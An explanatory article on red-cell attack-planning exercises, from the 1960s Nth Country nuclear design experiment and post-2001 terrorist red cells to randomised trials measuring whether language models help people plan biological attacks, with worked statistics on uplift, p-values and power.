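# Red-cell attack-planning exercises and the studies of AI uplift modelled on them

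## What is a red-cell planning exercise, and how does it become a test of AI?

In a red-cell planning exercise, people play the part of an attacker and write a plan that the attacker might write. Experts then judge how likely the plan is to work, but nobody carries it out. In an early case, the Nth Country Experiment of 1964–1967, a US weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. Since 2023, researchers and AI companies have used similar exercises to study large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They want to know whether people with an LLM write a better plan for a biological attack than people with only the internet.

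The terms "red team" and "red cell" come from military and security work, where people use them loosely. The University at Albany's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019) covers both in a single entry, which defines them as whoever acts as the surrogate adversary. Narrower definitions suit the AI studies better. A red team is any group of people assigned to act or think as an adversary to test a defence, a plan or a technology. A red cell is a small red team that works out an attack as a particular adversary would.

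Red teaming also has other meanings. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attack on an organisation that tests its security. *New Red Teaming Handbook published*, a notice from Britain's military doctrine centre, applies the term to critical-thinking techniques for countering bias, which don't require an imagined enemy. In AI, red-teaming often means searching a model for flaws, as recorded in *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. A red cell uses the model as a tool for planning an attack on an imagined target in the outside world, rather than attacking the model itself.

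### The parts of the exercise

Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so every exercise needs stand-ins. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run studies of this type. The interviewees described making do with students, professionals or subject experts, whose motives differ from a real attacker's. Some designs try to narrow this gap. One is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack planning. It set a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for participants. Planners in the biological part needed at least one relevant college course and could not have finished a degree in the field. Each then received about a page on the imagined attacker's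 life history and motives, to help them plan as that person would.

The cell works from a vignette, a written scenario that sets the imagined attacker's aims, target and resources. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study from the research institute RAND, used vignettes that specified the attacker's strategic aim, the location, the population under threat and the means available. Without a vignette, cells might plan attacks of very different sizes on very different budgets, and graders could not compare their plans fairly.

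There is also a rule about what information the planners may use, which largely determines what the exercise tests. If they may use only public sources, the exercise tests how much those sources help them, and adding a chatbot makes it a test of the chatbot. The rule is harder to enforce than it sounds. In a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked AI models on both the laptops and the network for some participants. They let participants read discussion forums but not post on them, so that nobody could ask a human expert for help. The choice of model also matters. Some developers give participants a model without safeguards, one that does not refuse dangerous requests, because they want to measure everything the model can do for a planner.

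At the end of the exercise, the cell submits an operation plan, the written attack plan on which it is judged. In some studies, participants instead write answers to a set of planning tasks. Experts called adjudicators grade this material. Mouton and colleagues chose adjudicators from both biology and security, because a plan with sound science still fails if its logistics are unworkable. Their scale ran from 1, for a plan with catastrophic flaws, to 9, for a flawless one. Under other rubrics, adjudicators also count critical failures, which are errors that would each be enough to make the plan fail.

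### From exercise to experiment

If a cell with a chatbot writes an alarming plan, that is worth knowing, but it does not show that the chatbot contributed. The same three people might have written the same plan using a search engine and journal articles.

To measure uplift, researchers add a comparison group, usually an internet-only group, which has ordinary online sources but not the AI model being tested. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than comparable people do without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable. A model can therefore provide a lot of dangerous information and still give little uplift, if people could find the same information with a short search.

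Uplift is therefore meaningful only relative to a stated comparison. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which the AI developer compared novices using its own model, Beam, with novices using a rival model, Kimi K3. The trial can inform a judgement about whether releasing Beam adds to the existing risk, but it cannot show how much more novices can do with either model than with the internet alone.

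Researchers can also compare people's plans with their own earlier ones. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, one group planned without a model on the first day and revised the plan with a model on the second. Nobody revised without a model, and most plans would probably improve with another day's work, so some of any gain may come from the extra time. The study also had a group that used the model from the start. Comparing that group with people planning for the first time without a model avoids the problem.

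Random assignment prevents volunteers from choosing their own group. If they could choose, the keenest users of AI might all pick the chatbot, and they might also be the better planners. With random assignment, only chance can make the groups differ at the outset, and the size of chance differences can be calculated. The groups may still be unequal, especially when there are only a handful of cells. A study with a comparison group and random assignment is called a randomised controlled trial (RCT), the same design used in medical research.

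Blinding participants is harder in these studies than in drug trials, where patients need not know whether they got the drug. Paskov and colleagues point out that people can see whether they have a chatbot, and that what they expect of it may change how they work. Researchers can still avoid telling the adjudicators which plans were made with a chatbot's help, as Gupta and colleagues did.

Finally, the test needs a main score chosen in advance. Adjudicators may grade each stage of a plan on accuracy, completeness, secrecy, chance of success and other criteria. With twenty such scores, one will quite likely favour the chatbot group by luck alone, and researchers who choose their main score after seeing the results can choose that one. Hong and colleagues guarded against this by publicly registering their main outcome beforehand.

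### A worked example, with invented numbers

Suppose eight cells receive the same vignette. All eight can use the internet, and four chosen by lot can also use an AI model. Adjudicators grade all eight plans on the 9-point scale. Each plan's score is the average of several grades, so scores can include half points.

| | Plan scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 2.5, 3.0, 4.5, 6.0 | 4.0 |
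| Internet and model | 3.5, 4.0, 5.5, 7.0 | 5.0 |

The uplift is 5.0 − 4.0 = 1 point as a difference, or 5.0 ÷ 4.0 = 1.25 ("25% better") as a ratio. The ratio sounds more impressive but is less meaningful, because a scale that starts at 1 has no true zero, and a plan graded 6 is not twice as likely to succeed as a plan graded 3. Ratios make more sense for counts, such as the share of people who finish a task.

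Is the one-point gap real? Imagine that the model made no difference at all. Each cell would then have earned the same score in either group, and the gap would be an accident of the draw. Eight plans can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways. In 32 of those splits the two averages differ by a point or more, in one direction or the other. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the model made no difference, and here it is 32 ÷ 70, or about 0.46. By convention researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, and this one is nowhere near. (A p-value of 0.46 does not mean a 46% chance that the model is useless. The calculation assumes a useless model from the start, so it cannot also give the odds of one.)

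A confidence interval is often more informative. It is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, and the method behind a 95% interval captures the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. For these eight plans, the standard formula gives an interval from −1.7 to +3.7 points, so the model could make plans quite a bit worse or turn a poor plan into a good one. Reporting only "no significant difference" would be accurate but would leave out how large the harm or benefit could be.

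A trial with eight cells has low statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. If the model truly adds one point, and plans vary as much as they do here, such a trial will reach significance roughly one time in eight. With 40 plans in each group, the chance rises to about 80%. The same one-point gap would then have a p-value of about 0.006 and a confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.7. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that the score differences in the first two published trials could have been significant with many more participants.

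Statistical power depends on the number of plans. Twenty-four people in cells of three produce only eight, and adding adjudicators makes each grade more reliable but doesn't increase that number. Even a large sample can give too little power if hardly anyone succeeds. Hong and colleagues had 153 participants, but so few in either group completed the main sequence of tasks that the 95% interval for the ratio of their success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. That range is consistent with the model cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

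A statistically significant gain can still be too small to matter. With thousands of plans, even a gain of a tenth of a point would be significant. Gupta and colleagues therefore set two requirements before they began. A gain had to be significant at the 5% level, after a correction that makes the test stricter the more scores it covers, and it had to be at least 10% of the scale's range, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 9. The invented gap above is large enough but still fails, because eight plans are too few to show that it is more than luck.

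### Planning trials and the tests they resemble

A planning trial is an uplift study whose outcome is a graded plan or written answers to planning tasks. People often mention its results alongside those of three other kinds of test, which measure different things.

Question-and-answer benchmarks test a model without a user. The Frontier Model Forum, in its guide to biological safety tests, describes them as sets of questions or tasks that are easy to repeat and usually automated, which makes them cheap to run and good for comparing models. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, but it remained unclear whether a novice could use that knowledge. A person may ask the wrong question or fail to notice a wrong answer. *LLM Novice Uplift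 on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) falls between a benchmark and a planning exercise. Researchers gave novices benchmark tasks and let some of them work with several models for up to 13 hours. This measured uplift in people, but on set questions rather than on making a coherent plan.

In a tabletop exercise, the participants play the defenders rather than the attackers, which makes them a "blue team" in the Albany glossary's terms. A facilitator feeds officials, doctors or emergency planners news of an unfolding attack, and they talk through what they would do. The organisers usually write the attack in advance and make it succeed far enough to give the defenders something to do. The exercise can expose a confused chain of command or a shortage of vaccine, but it gives no evidence that anyone could mount the attack, because the organisers assume that when they write the script.

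Laboratory trials and planning trials both use a comparison group and random assignment, but participants in a laboratory trial do physical laboratory work with harmless materials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls what such a trial measures "real uplift", as opposed to help with hypothetical attack scenarios. The distinction depends largely on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and can hardly put into words, such as recognising by eye that a reaction has gone far enough.

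Adjudicators in a planning trial grade only the plan for an attack and never see it carried out. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls the company's own text-based trials "imperfect proxies" because a real attempt would also depend on tacit knowledge, access to materials and the attacker's persistence.

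## What did the Nth Country Experiment test, and what did it show?

In the 1950s, US intelligence analysts worried about a "4th country" that would build nuclear weapons after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. France became that country with its first test in early 1960. Analysts then began to speak of the "Nth country problem", because nobody knew how many more would follow (National Security Archive, 2025). In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers in the 1970s.

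How fast the number of countries with the bomb could grow depended partly on secrecy. If nobody could design a bomb without secret information, guarding that information would hold the number down. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes a widespread belief after the Second World War that the atomic bomb had a single secret, which one country could pass to another on "a few pieces of paper". Frank, a weapons physicist who helped to run the experiment, doubted this. He said stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but understanding was much harder to transfer. One large secret was also already out. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, who testified in 1945 that the "big secret" was "that the thing went off".

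The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, designed nuclear weapons for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency then in charge of them. In the spring of 1964, the laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon as if they were working for a small country. In modern terms, they were a red team testing secrecy as a defence.

### The rules

Frank (1967), in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, splits the technical task of a would-be nuclear country in two. It must produce the nuclear material, and it must design a weapon. Livermore tested only the second. The rules told the physicists to assume that any material could be made in any shape, which removed manufacturing and procurement from the exercise, and the laboratory ignored the political obstacles too. What remained was a question about design: could a few well-trained people,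 with modest effort and no classified information, design a credible nuclear explosive with a "militarily significant yield"? (The yield is the energy that the explosion releases.)

Nobody put a number on "militarily significant". When people later asked the designers whether they had been given a definition, they could cite only the original proposal, which described a weapon that would noticeably affect a small nation's foreign relations if the nation built a few. This vignette gave the designers a purpose but no enemy, budget or target yield. The laboratory filled in details as needed. For example, when the designers were weighing two bomb materials, an "Nth Country Treasury Department" told them that the country could produce only one.

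David Dobson and David Pipkorn began in May 1964, and Robert Selden joined them in March 1965. All three had finished their PhDs in 1964, in areas of physics far from weapons work; Selden had studied liquid helium. In his job interview, Selden tried to mention all the nuclear physics he knew, and he found it strange that the interviewer didn't mind how little it was. He understood why only when he reached Livermore and heard about the experiment.

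The designers could read anything unclassified that they could find. Keeping classified information from them was harder, because they worked inside a weapons laboratory among colleagues who knew how real weapons worked. The laboratory therefore required the designers and the committee that oversaw them to communicate about the work only in writing, which Dobson and colleagues explain was to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". US law treats most information about nuclear explosives as secret no matter who produces it, so the designers' own notebooks were classified from the first page, and they needed a security clearance to work on them.

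The designers also kept a record of everything that might have contaminated the result, including the buildings they had entered, the open days they had attended and an odd paperweight on a neighbour's desk. Selden once heard a colleague in the next office start drawing on a blackboard, caught the word "detonation" and left. The designers noticed that many of the remarks they recorded were possible hints only because the speaker was likely to know the answer.

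This is an early version of a problem researchers now have with comparison groups. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, warns that people who are supposed to work without AI may use commercial tools after hours. That restriction is perhaps harder to enforce on dozens of volunteers with chatbots on their phones than on three physicists who had to be kept away from a filing cabinet.

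The committee also played the small country's technical staff. The designers could request a calculation or an experiment, and the laboratory's support groups would reply with a result based on openly available techniques. For calculations, the designers received the answers but not the computer codes. The committee answered the designers' questions but volunteered nothing. Frank compared this to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road goes to Boston, but not that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

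That rule made the work harder for the designers, who thought that coming up with the right questions was a major part of the problem. Colleagues, and now chatbots, often mention things a person did not think to ask about, but the designers had neither.

Other rules slowed the designers down. Frank thought they lacked a "vital feedback process", since they could not explain and defend their ideas to a larger group of equally able scientists. The designers complained that written exchanges led to misunderstandings and that wording their requests took a great deal of time. Early on they postponed some requests and dropped others for fear of looking foolish in front of senior staff. A real country's design team would have had fewer of these problems.

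But a real country would also have had to supply the support staff. At Livermore, experienced weapons scientists filled that role, and when asked for an experiment, they could answer on paper instead of running it. It is unclear whether the rules made the task easier or harder overall.

### Three years, mostly part-time

The laboratory planned a one-year project because Dobson and Pipkorn had one-year appointments. They had agreed to work on it half-time. The laboratory later renewed the appointments, and the work continued until April 1967. The project took about three person-years, and Dobson and colleagues estimate that almost half of that went into the final report and other documentation.

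Looking back, the designers divided their progress into three phases:

- In the first they grasped the basic concepts, reaching about the level of a public report on the Nth country problem that the National Planning Association, a private policy group, had issued in 1960.
- In the second they turned the concepts into numbers and, by December 1965, had a first complete design.
- In the third, during 1966, they calculated in more detail how a device would behave, and this led to the final design.

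The third phase was unplanned. The committee had let the designers decide when they were finished, and towards the end of 1965 they thought one more set of calculations would take "a month or two". It took most of a year, and Selden later told audiences that "it was incredible how we kept underestimating the time". The designers also did not foresee that the calculations would bring what they later called a completely new level of understanding. In Frank's summary report, they admit that they would have submitted a second-phase design if they had known how long the work would take.

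The quality of the design that Livermore eventually judged therefore depended surprisingly heavily on a bad estimate of how long the work would take. If the laboratory had held the designers to the original year, it would have had no complete design to judge. A deadline at the end of 1965 would have produced the second-phase design. The designers assessed that design in hindsight, but the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's secrets, has blacked out most of their assessment. People work differently when they have a deadline, though, and the designers said that in the first year and a half they worked hardest when the committee wanted to see their notebooks.

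The designers also assumed that the test would end the experiment, whereas a real weapons programme would treat a test as one step in development. People building a device learn from building it, and can make changes before and after the first test. The designers had to get it right the first time, on paper, and they thought this made their final design harder to submit than one for a test they would take part in. The three person-years are therefore a poor guide to how long a country would need. A team willing to try something, fail and try again might have needed less time for the first design and more for everything after it.

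The test, in April 1967, was hypothetical. The laboratory told the designers to assume that someone had built and exploded their device, then gave them a set of results to interpret. In February the designers had made what the briefing calls the "traditional last-minute" change to a yield prediction, as real weapon designers do. On 10 April the committee gave them a small party with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club".

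Dobson and Selden then briefed officials on the work, taking turns like Huntley and Brinkley, the two anchors of a popular evening news programme. They rehearsed at Livermore and the RAND Corporation before going to Washington, where their audiences included the AEC commissioners, the CIA and the State Department. RAND was a natural place to rehearse because it had published a memorandum on the Nth country problem in 1960. Two people there also received the 1969 report. The released text does not record how RAND's staff responded to the briefing, and nothing in it links the briefing to the study of AI and biological attacks that Mouton and colleagues published at RAND more than half a century later.

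### Would it have worked?

According to the laboratory's 1969 report, the experiment succeeded. Anyone could repeat this and say that physicists had carried out such an experiment using only unclassified sources, but almost any further detail was secret. In a notice that the National Security Archive published with the report, the State Department told officials that three young physicists had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". The journalist Stober (2003) went a little further in *No Experience Necessary*, writing that people with no nuclear knowledge could design "a working atom bomb".

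The grounds for this verdict are still mostly secret. According to Burr, the Department of Energy released parts of the summary report in 1995, after the National Security Archive requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Archive published the 1969 report only in January 2025, with most of its technical pages blacked out, and has appealed the deletions. Frank writes in the preface to the summary report that the experiment's conclusions can be put in two statements and that the cost figures supply a third, but reviewers have removed all three.

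The released pages contain a few sentences of the technical judgement. The designers believed their final design was credible without a test. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, the two Livermore physicists who reviewed it, wrote that confidence in the expected yield was "unwarranted". They also reported that the laboratory's own calculations, using codes the designers did not have, differed from two of the designers' numbers. The released pages do not give the size or direction of the differences.

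In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012), who writes about the history of nuclear secrecy, took these fragments as a reason for doubt. He pointed out that nothing in the summary report implies that anyone but the designers expected the device to work as planned. He guessed that it would have yielded a few kilotons at most (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) calls the outcome undetermined.

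Dobson told a journalist in 2003 that Frank had taken the designers aside after their last presentation at Livermore and said that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb. Wellerstein finds the phrase too vague to settle much, which seems fair. Dobson was also recalling a private remark from 35 years earlier.

Still, the 1969 report weakens the doubters' case, because Wellerstein wrote before its release and could not have considered its plain statement that the experiment was successful. The evidence is also less contradictory than it looks, since the surviving criticism is about confidence in a prediction, and a device can explode with great force and still miss its designers' prediction. Most likely, Livermore expected a militarily interesting explosion from a device whose designers could not have known how big it would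 be. That is an inference from fragmentary evidence, and it is less certain because nobody had defined a pass mark. If "militarily significant" had meant a particular number of kilotons, the laboratory could have declared a pass or a fail without revealing anything about the design.

Eby and Germain had another objection, which did not depend on secret calculations. The designers had considered two basic types of bomb and said they could have submitted a design of the simpler type much sooner. They chose the other partly because they saw it as a "more sophisticated" and "hence appealing" problem. They also expected it to offer more scope for later development. Eby and Germain thought this a logical choice for a scientist, but remarked that an Nth country's government might care more about quick results. They also doubted that such a government would ask its weapon scientists to judge what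 was best for the national economy in the long run, as the designers had done when they chose a material.

Choosing the harder type of bomb makes the experiment a more impressive demonstration that outsiders can design one. It is a flaw if the experiment is meant to imitate a real country, because the choice reflected the priorities of three ambitious young researchers instead of a government's. It also makes the figure of three person-years harder to interpret, since a government in a hurry would probably have set its scientists a different task.

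When someone at the briefings asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank in effect said no. Livermore selected its physicists strictly, and its postdoctoral researchers more strictly still, because it wanted people who could do independent research. Frank placed the three in the top quarter of American physicists with PhDs. "No experience necessary" is accurate about weapons experience, but it could mislead a reader about how much ability and training the task took.

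### The part that was left out

The summary report includes C. R. Henry's rough estimate of what it would take to turn the design into weapons. He imagined a small complex that could make five to ten weapons a year, with about ten buildings and a staff of about 400. He kept the cost down by placing it inside an existing munitions site and skipping some US safety practices. Making the nuclear material was the major expense. A typical estimate for the plant was $60 million, with running costs of around $10 million a year, in 1960s prices. Henry did not estimate how long construction would take.

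A staff of 400 does more than a hundred times as much work in a single year as the designers did in the whole experiment. Wellerstein likewise says that designing a bomb on paper is nothing compared with producing the material, making the parts and assembling the device without getting killed. The design still matters, since a country that cannot design a weapon has no use for the factory. But an exercise that assumes the most expensive step is already done cannot show how close anyone is to having a bomb.

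The assumption was reasonable for Livermore's question, because a government may well be able to afford a factory. It is much less reasonable when people use the experiment to argue about terrorists, as many have since 2001. Selden thought a terrorist bomb "certainly possible", but only for a group with great technical skill and a lot of resources. Wellerstein adds that terrorists might settle for a far smaller explosion than a government would want, in which case they would have no reason to attempt a design as complicated as the Livermore one. The experiment's result is therefore unlikely to carry over unchanged to a group with different aims and much less money.

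### One success and no comparison

Suppose that the sceptics are wrong and the design would have worked. What follows?

The experiment therefore showed that secret information was not necessary to design a bomb. People who believed in a secret on a few pieces of paper were claiming that nobody could design a bomb without it, and one counterexample is enough to refute that claim, so Livermore needed only one team and no comparison group. A failure would have taught Livermore less, because the designers might have been unlucky or badly chosen, and another three might have succeeded the next year.

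One success in one attempt does not show that similar teams would usually succeed. By the standard exact method, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Ten successes in ten attempts would have raised the lower end to about 69%.

Even that calculation is generous, because it treats the team as a random draw from the teams that Nth countries might assemble, whereas Livermore drew it from its own recruits. The designers saw this problem. In the summary report they hoped their work would help in judging how hard it would be for a country to develop a bomb, but they called that judgement "clearly outside the scope" of their part.

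The experiment could not show how much secrecy slowed the team, because Livermore had no equally able team with full access to the classified files for comparison. If such a team had finished in six person-months, secrecy would have multiplied the work by six. If it had taken three person-years, as the actual team did, secrecy would have made no difference. Similarly, to measure how much the open literature of the 1950s and 1960s helped, Livermore would have needed a team that could read only what was public in 1945.

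Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a handbook published the year before the experiment began, call a study with this weakness a "one-shot case study" and class it as pre-experimental. In such a study, one group receives a treatment and researchers observe the result, with nothing to compare it to. Campbell and Stanley hold that an experiment cannot be interpreted without internal validity, meaning that one can tell whether the treatment made a difference in the case at hand. They distinguish this from external validity, which is whether the result would hold for other people and settings.

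The Nth Country Experiment has no internal validity in this sense, but it hardly needed any, because Livermore was asking whether something could be done, not what caused it. Later readers go wrong when they use the result to argue about causes, for example to claim that classification is pointless.

A comparison group would have fixed the first weakness but not the second. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets standards for studies of people working with and without AI, advises readers to treat even a randomised trial as evidence about one specific combination of people, task and system. At Livermore, that combination was three unusually good physicists with excellent support, working at an unhurried pace on a problem they had partly chosen themselves.

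The 1969 report lists a question to Dobson and Selden about what information they would tell their spies to steal, given all they now understood. At least one person who heard the briefing seems to have wanted to know how much secret information would have helped. The released text does not include the answer, which would have been only an opinion because the two designers had never tried the problem with stolen papers.

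## How did governments use terrorist red cells after 2001?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies used red cells to imagine how terrorists might strike next. The Nth Country Experiment had tested whether a nuclear weapon could be designed, which a single workable design could settle. Red cells could not settle their question this way, because a team can always think of one more target. However long its list grows, the team cannot tell which targets a real group would choose, or whether it has missed the one that matters.

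People who defend such exercises often quote the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, which found "a failure of imagination". American Diplomacy's *Hurricane Katrina and Terrorism* (2005) summarises the charge: security agencies had not appreciated that terrorists could use everyday things, such as airliners, as weapons. Roll Call's *How Creative Thinking Could Help Prevent the Next 9/11* (2016) lists several novelists who had recognised this possibility, including Tom Clancy, whose 1994 thriller *Debt of Honor* has a pilot fly his plane into the US Capitol.

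Michael Scheuer, who once ran the CIA's Osama bin Laden unit, disagreed with the Commission. *Novel Approach*, an article by Marisa Katz in The New Republic, quotes his view that the scale of the attack was imaginable and that intelligence officers had spent most of a decade gathering the warnings. If he is right, the government failed to use what it knew, and hiring people with more imagination would not have helped much. The two best-known red cells were already running when the Commission reported in July 2004, so its finding helped to justify them but did not create them.

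### Insiders at the CIA, novelists at Homeland Security

George Tenet, the director of the CIA, created its Red Cell the day after the attacks, according to Clement, in *The Early Years of Intel Integration*. He drew mainly on the agency's own analysts, who worked at first on terrorist threats. The CyberWire's *The Red Cell* dates the cell to 13 September and says he wanted people "willing to take their analysis to a whole new zip code". (Tenet seems to have given the order on the evening of the 12th, and his analysts to have set up the cell the next morning.)

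The idea of formally challenging the CIA's judgements predates the 2001 attacks. William Colby, then the agency's director, proposed a way to do this after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Nobody put his proposal into practice, but *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* traces the later Red Cell partly to lessons from that failure.

Playing the attacker is only one way the CIA's Red Cell challenges conventional wisdom. The Belfer Center's *CIA Red Cell*, a notice for a Harvard seminar, describes the unit as a small group of senior analysts who do this across "the full range of intelligence challenges".

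The Analytic Red Cell at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) fits the name better. *Homeland Security Employs Imagination* (2009), a blog post quoting a June 2004 Washington Post article, describes how about 20 people met for a day in leased offices near Washington and split into smaller groups, each with its own question. One group considered how a terrorist would target that month's G-8 summit in Georgia, and another considered why terrorists had not hit the United States since 2001. The participants included futurists, philosophers, programmers, a pop musician and a thriller writer.

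The thriller writer Brad Meltzer recalls in *Heroes For A Day* that the programme's staff would email him a target and he would imagine a way to attack it. He then joined a session in northern Virginia with a chemist, a professor of Middle Eastern studies and former CIA and FBI employees. The professor suggested motives, the former agents pointed out possible security flaws, the chemist handled the technical side and Meltzer thought like one of his own villains. He writes that they could "flatten some piece of America in minutes" and that he went home terrified "because it was so easy".

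That ease is hard to interpret. Meltzer told The New Republic that the experts in his group corrected his wilder ideas, so the plots did meet some criticism. But the group had former federal agents to tell it where security was weak, as few terrorist groups do, and it did not have to buy, build or transport anything.

The participants tended to be enthusiastic. Roll Call reports that Brad Thor, another thriller writer, called it "easily the most aggressive, forward-thinking program" he had seen the federal government start. Other institutions also ran exercises. Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory, held a three-day "red game" on terrorism in July 2003. *Red Gaming in Support of the War on Terrorism* (Moore, Whitley and Craft, 2004) summarises the game for the public.

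### One exercise, about a hurricane

Perhaps the best-documented product of the DHS cell is a September 2004 report called *How Terrorists Might Exploit a Hurricane*. William Arkin, a military analyst, published it on his Washington Post blog a year later, and Farber (2005) forwarded Arkin's comments to a mailing list as *DHS Report*.

DHS had asked the cell "to speculate on possible terrorist exploitation of a high category hurricane". As Arkin quotes it, the request included no group, budget or target, so the cell had much less information than a modern vignette would give it. According to Arkin, 35 experts worked on the question in a conference room at Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm.

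The cell produced four pages, with a summary that begins, "Terrorists are unlikely to exploit a hurricane." It conceded that a group like al-Qaida might try to time an attack to a storm if it already had one planned elsewhere in the region or the country.

It is less clear who read the report. DHS marked it "For Official Use Only" and forbade anyone to share it without permission. The cell normally sent its reports to analysts across the intelligence agencies, who compared them with information about actual threats. Arkin guessed that the cell also wanted this report to warn federal and local law enforcement. There is no public record of anyone changing a plan because of it.

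Arkin thought the analysis inane and asked whether it had taken experts to reach that conclusion. This seems a little harsh, because people invited to imagine attacks have good reason to come up with a frightening one, and these people reported that the idea was a poor one. But "unlikely" could mean one chance in five or one in ten thousand, and a hurricane season with no terrorist attack would fit either reading. Without a number, nobody could later check whether the cell had judged well.

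A reader who commented on Schneier's *Terrorists and Hurricanes* (2005) made a better case for the programme. The reader wrote that creative people would naturally produce film plots, because DHS had hired them to do so. The useful work would come afterwards, if someone looked for the defence that would help against the most plots. This does not require knowing which plot is most likely, though the cost of the defence still matters.

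### The Pentagon's advisers on why red teams fail

In September 2003 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*. The report covers three types of red team: stand-ins for an adversary, devil's advocates who criticise a plan, and boards that offer independent judgement. The board's chairman called the Pentagon's record with them "mixed at best", but the report called for more of them, partly because terrorists were harder to spy on than the Soviet Union had been.

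Most of the failures they list concern the organisation around the team. A team may tell its sponsor what it thinks the sponsor wants to hear. It may be so far removed from decisions that nobody listens, or it may leak its findings and lose the trust of the people it advises. Teams that play an adversary also have a problem called mirror-imaging, in which they attribute their own culture and assumptions to the enemy.

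The report's historical examples show how a sponsor can spoil a good exercise. In May 1942 the Japanese navy war-gamed its plan for the battle of Midway. The presiding officer, Rear Admiral Ugaki, overrode the umpires when they ruled against the Japanese side. When someone asked how the carrier force would respond if enemy carriers appeared on its flank, as they later did in the battle, the vague answer suggested that there was no plan. The US military billed Millennium Challenge 2002 as an experiment in which the officer playing the enemy commander would have some freedom to act. According to the Defense Science Board, the organisers controlled events so tightly that it was more of a demonstration.

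One Pentagon programme closely resembled the Nth Country Experiment. The Countermeasures Hands-On Program asked about half a dozen young officers and civilians, most of them recent engineering graduates, to work on a problem in defeating US missile defences without classified information about those defences. They designed countermeasures and often built them, using commercial software and standard machine tools, and several of the devices went on to flight tests. After more than a dozen of these projects, the board still could not tell whether the programme had influenced missile defence much.

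The terrorist red cells had no equivalent of a flight test. Even good evidence from hardware had little visible effect, and the only obvious reasons a plot devised in a conference room might have had more are that it is easier to understand and more frightening.

The board still valued the method in 2008, when its summer study urged red teaming throughout the Pentagon, from policy down to operations, according to *New Threats Must Drive Big DoD Changes* (2009). A presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction had been more guarded in 2005. It encouraged red teams but warned the agencies not to leave independent thinking to special offices, because every analyst should be doing it.

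### Why bioterrorism seemed to need them

Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from the many past fires, but large biological attacks by terrorists are so rare that counting them is almost no help in estimating the risk. If a country has had none in 30 years, and the chance of an attack is the same every year, the upper end of a 95% confidence range for that annual chance is still about 10%. The record is therefore consistent with anything from almost no risk to about one attack a decade.

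The chance of an attack is also likely to change, because terrorists, unlike natural disasters, respond to defences. If they learn that a city has stockpiled one vaccine, they can choose a different disease. A red cell offers a way around both problems. It doesn't rely on counting past attacks, and its members can study a defence and consider how they would respond to it.

Very little is public about red cells that planned biological attacks. The published accounts of the DHS programme describe no biological attack plan, and the Defense Science Board's survey of Pentagon red teams covers no team that wrote one. Project Bacchus, a Pentagon project that began before the 2001 attacks, had people assemble equipment rather than write an attack plan. Secrecy may explain much of the gap, since DHS restricted the cell's reports and Meltzer says he cannot reveal his targets. Researchers who began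 to test chatbots in 2023 therefore had little published work to consult on how well people plan biological attacks without a chatbot.

DHS also tried to calculate the risk of bioterrorism. It completed its first assessment in January 2006, according to an interim report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The assessment was a computer model that covered 28 biological agents and used an event tree, which breaks an attack into stages. Experts estimated the probability of each outcome at each stage, including the terrorists' choices.

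The National Research Council reviewed the model in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) and found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted its results. The council's deeper objection was that experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions as if those decisions were chance events. It argued that the analysis should calculate the probability of an attacker choosing a course of action rather than take it as an input.

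In a hypothetical example, a successful attack on target A does 100 units of harm and one on target B does 80. An attack on either target succeeds half the time. Experts estimate a 60% chance that terrorists will choose A. The government then guards A, which cuts the success rate there to 10%.

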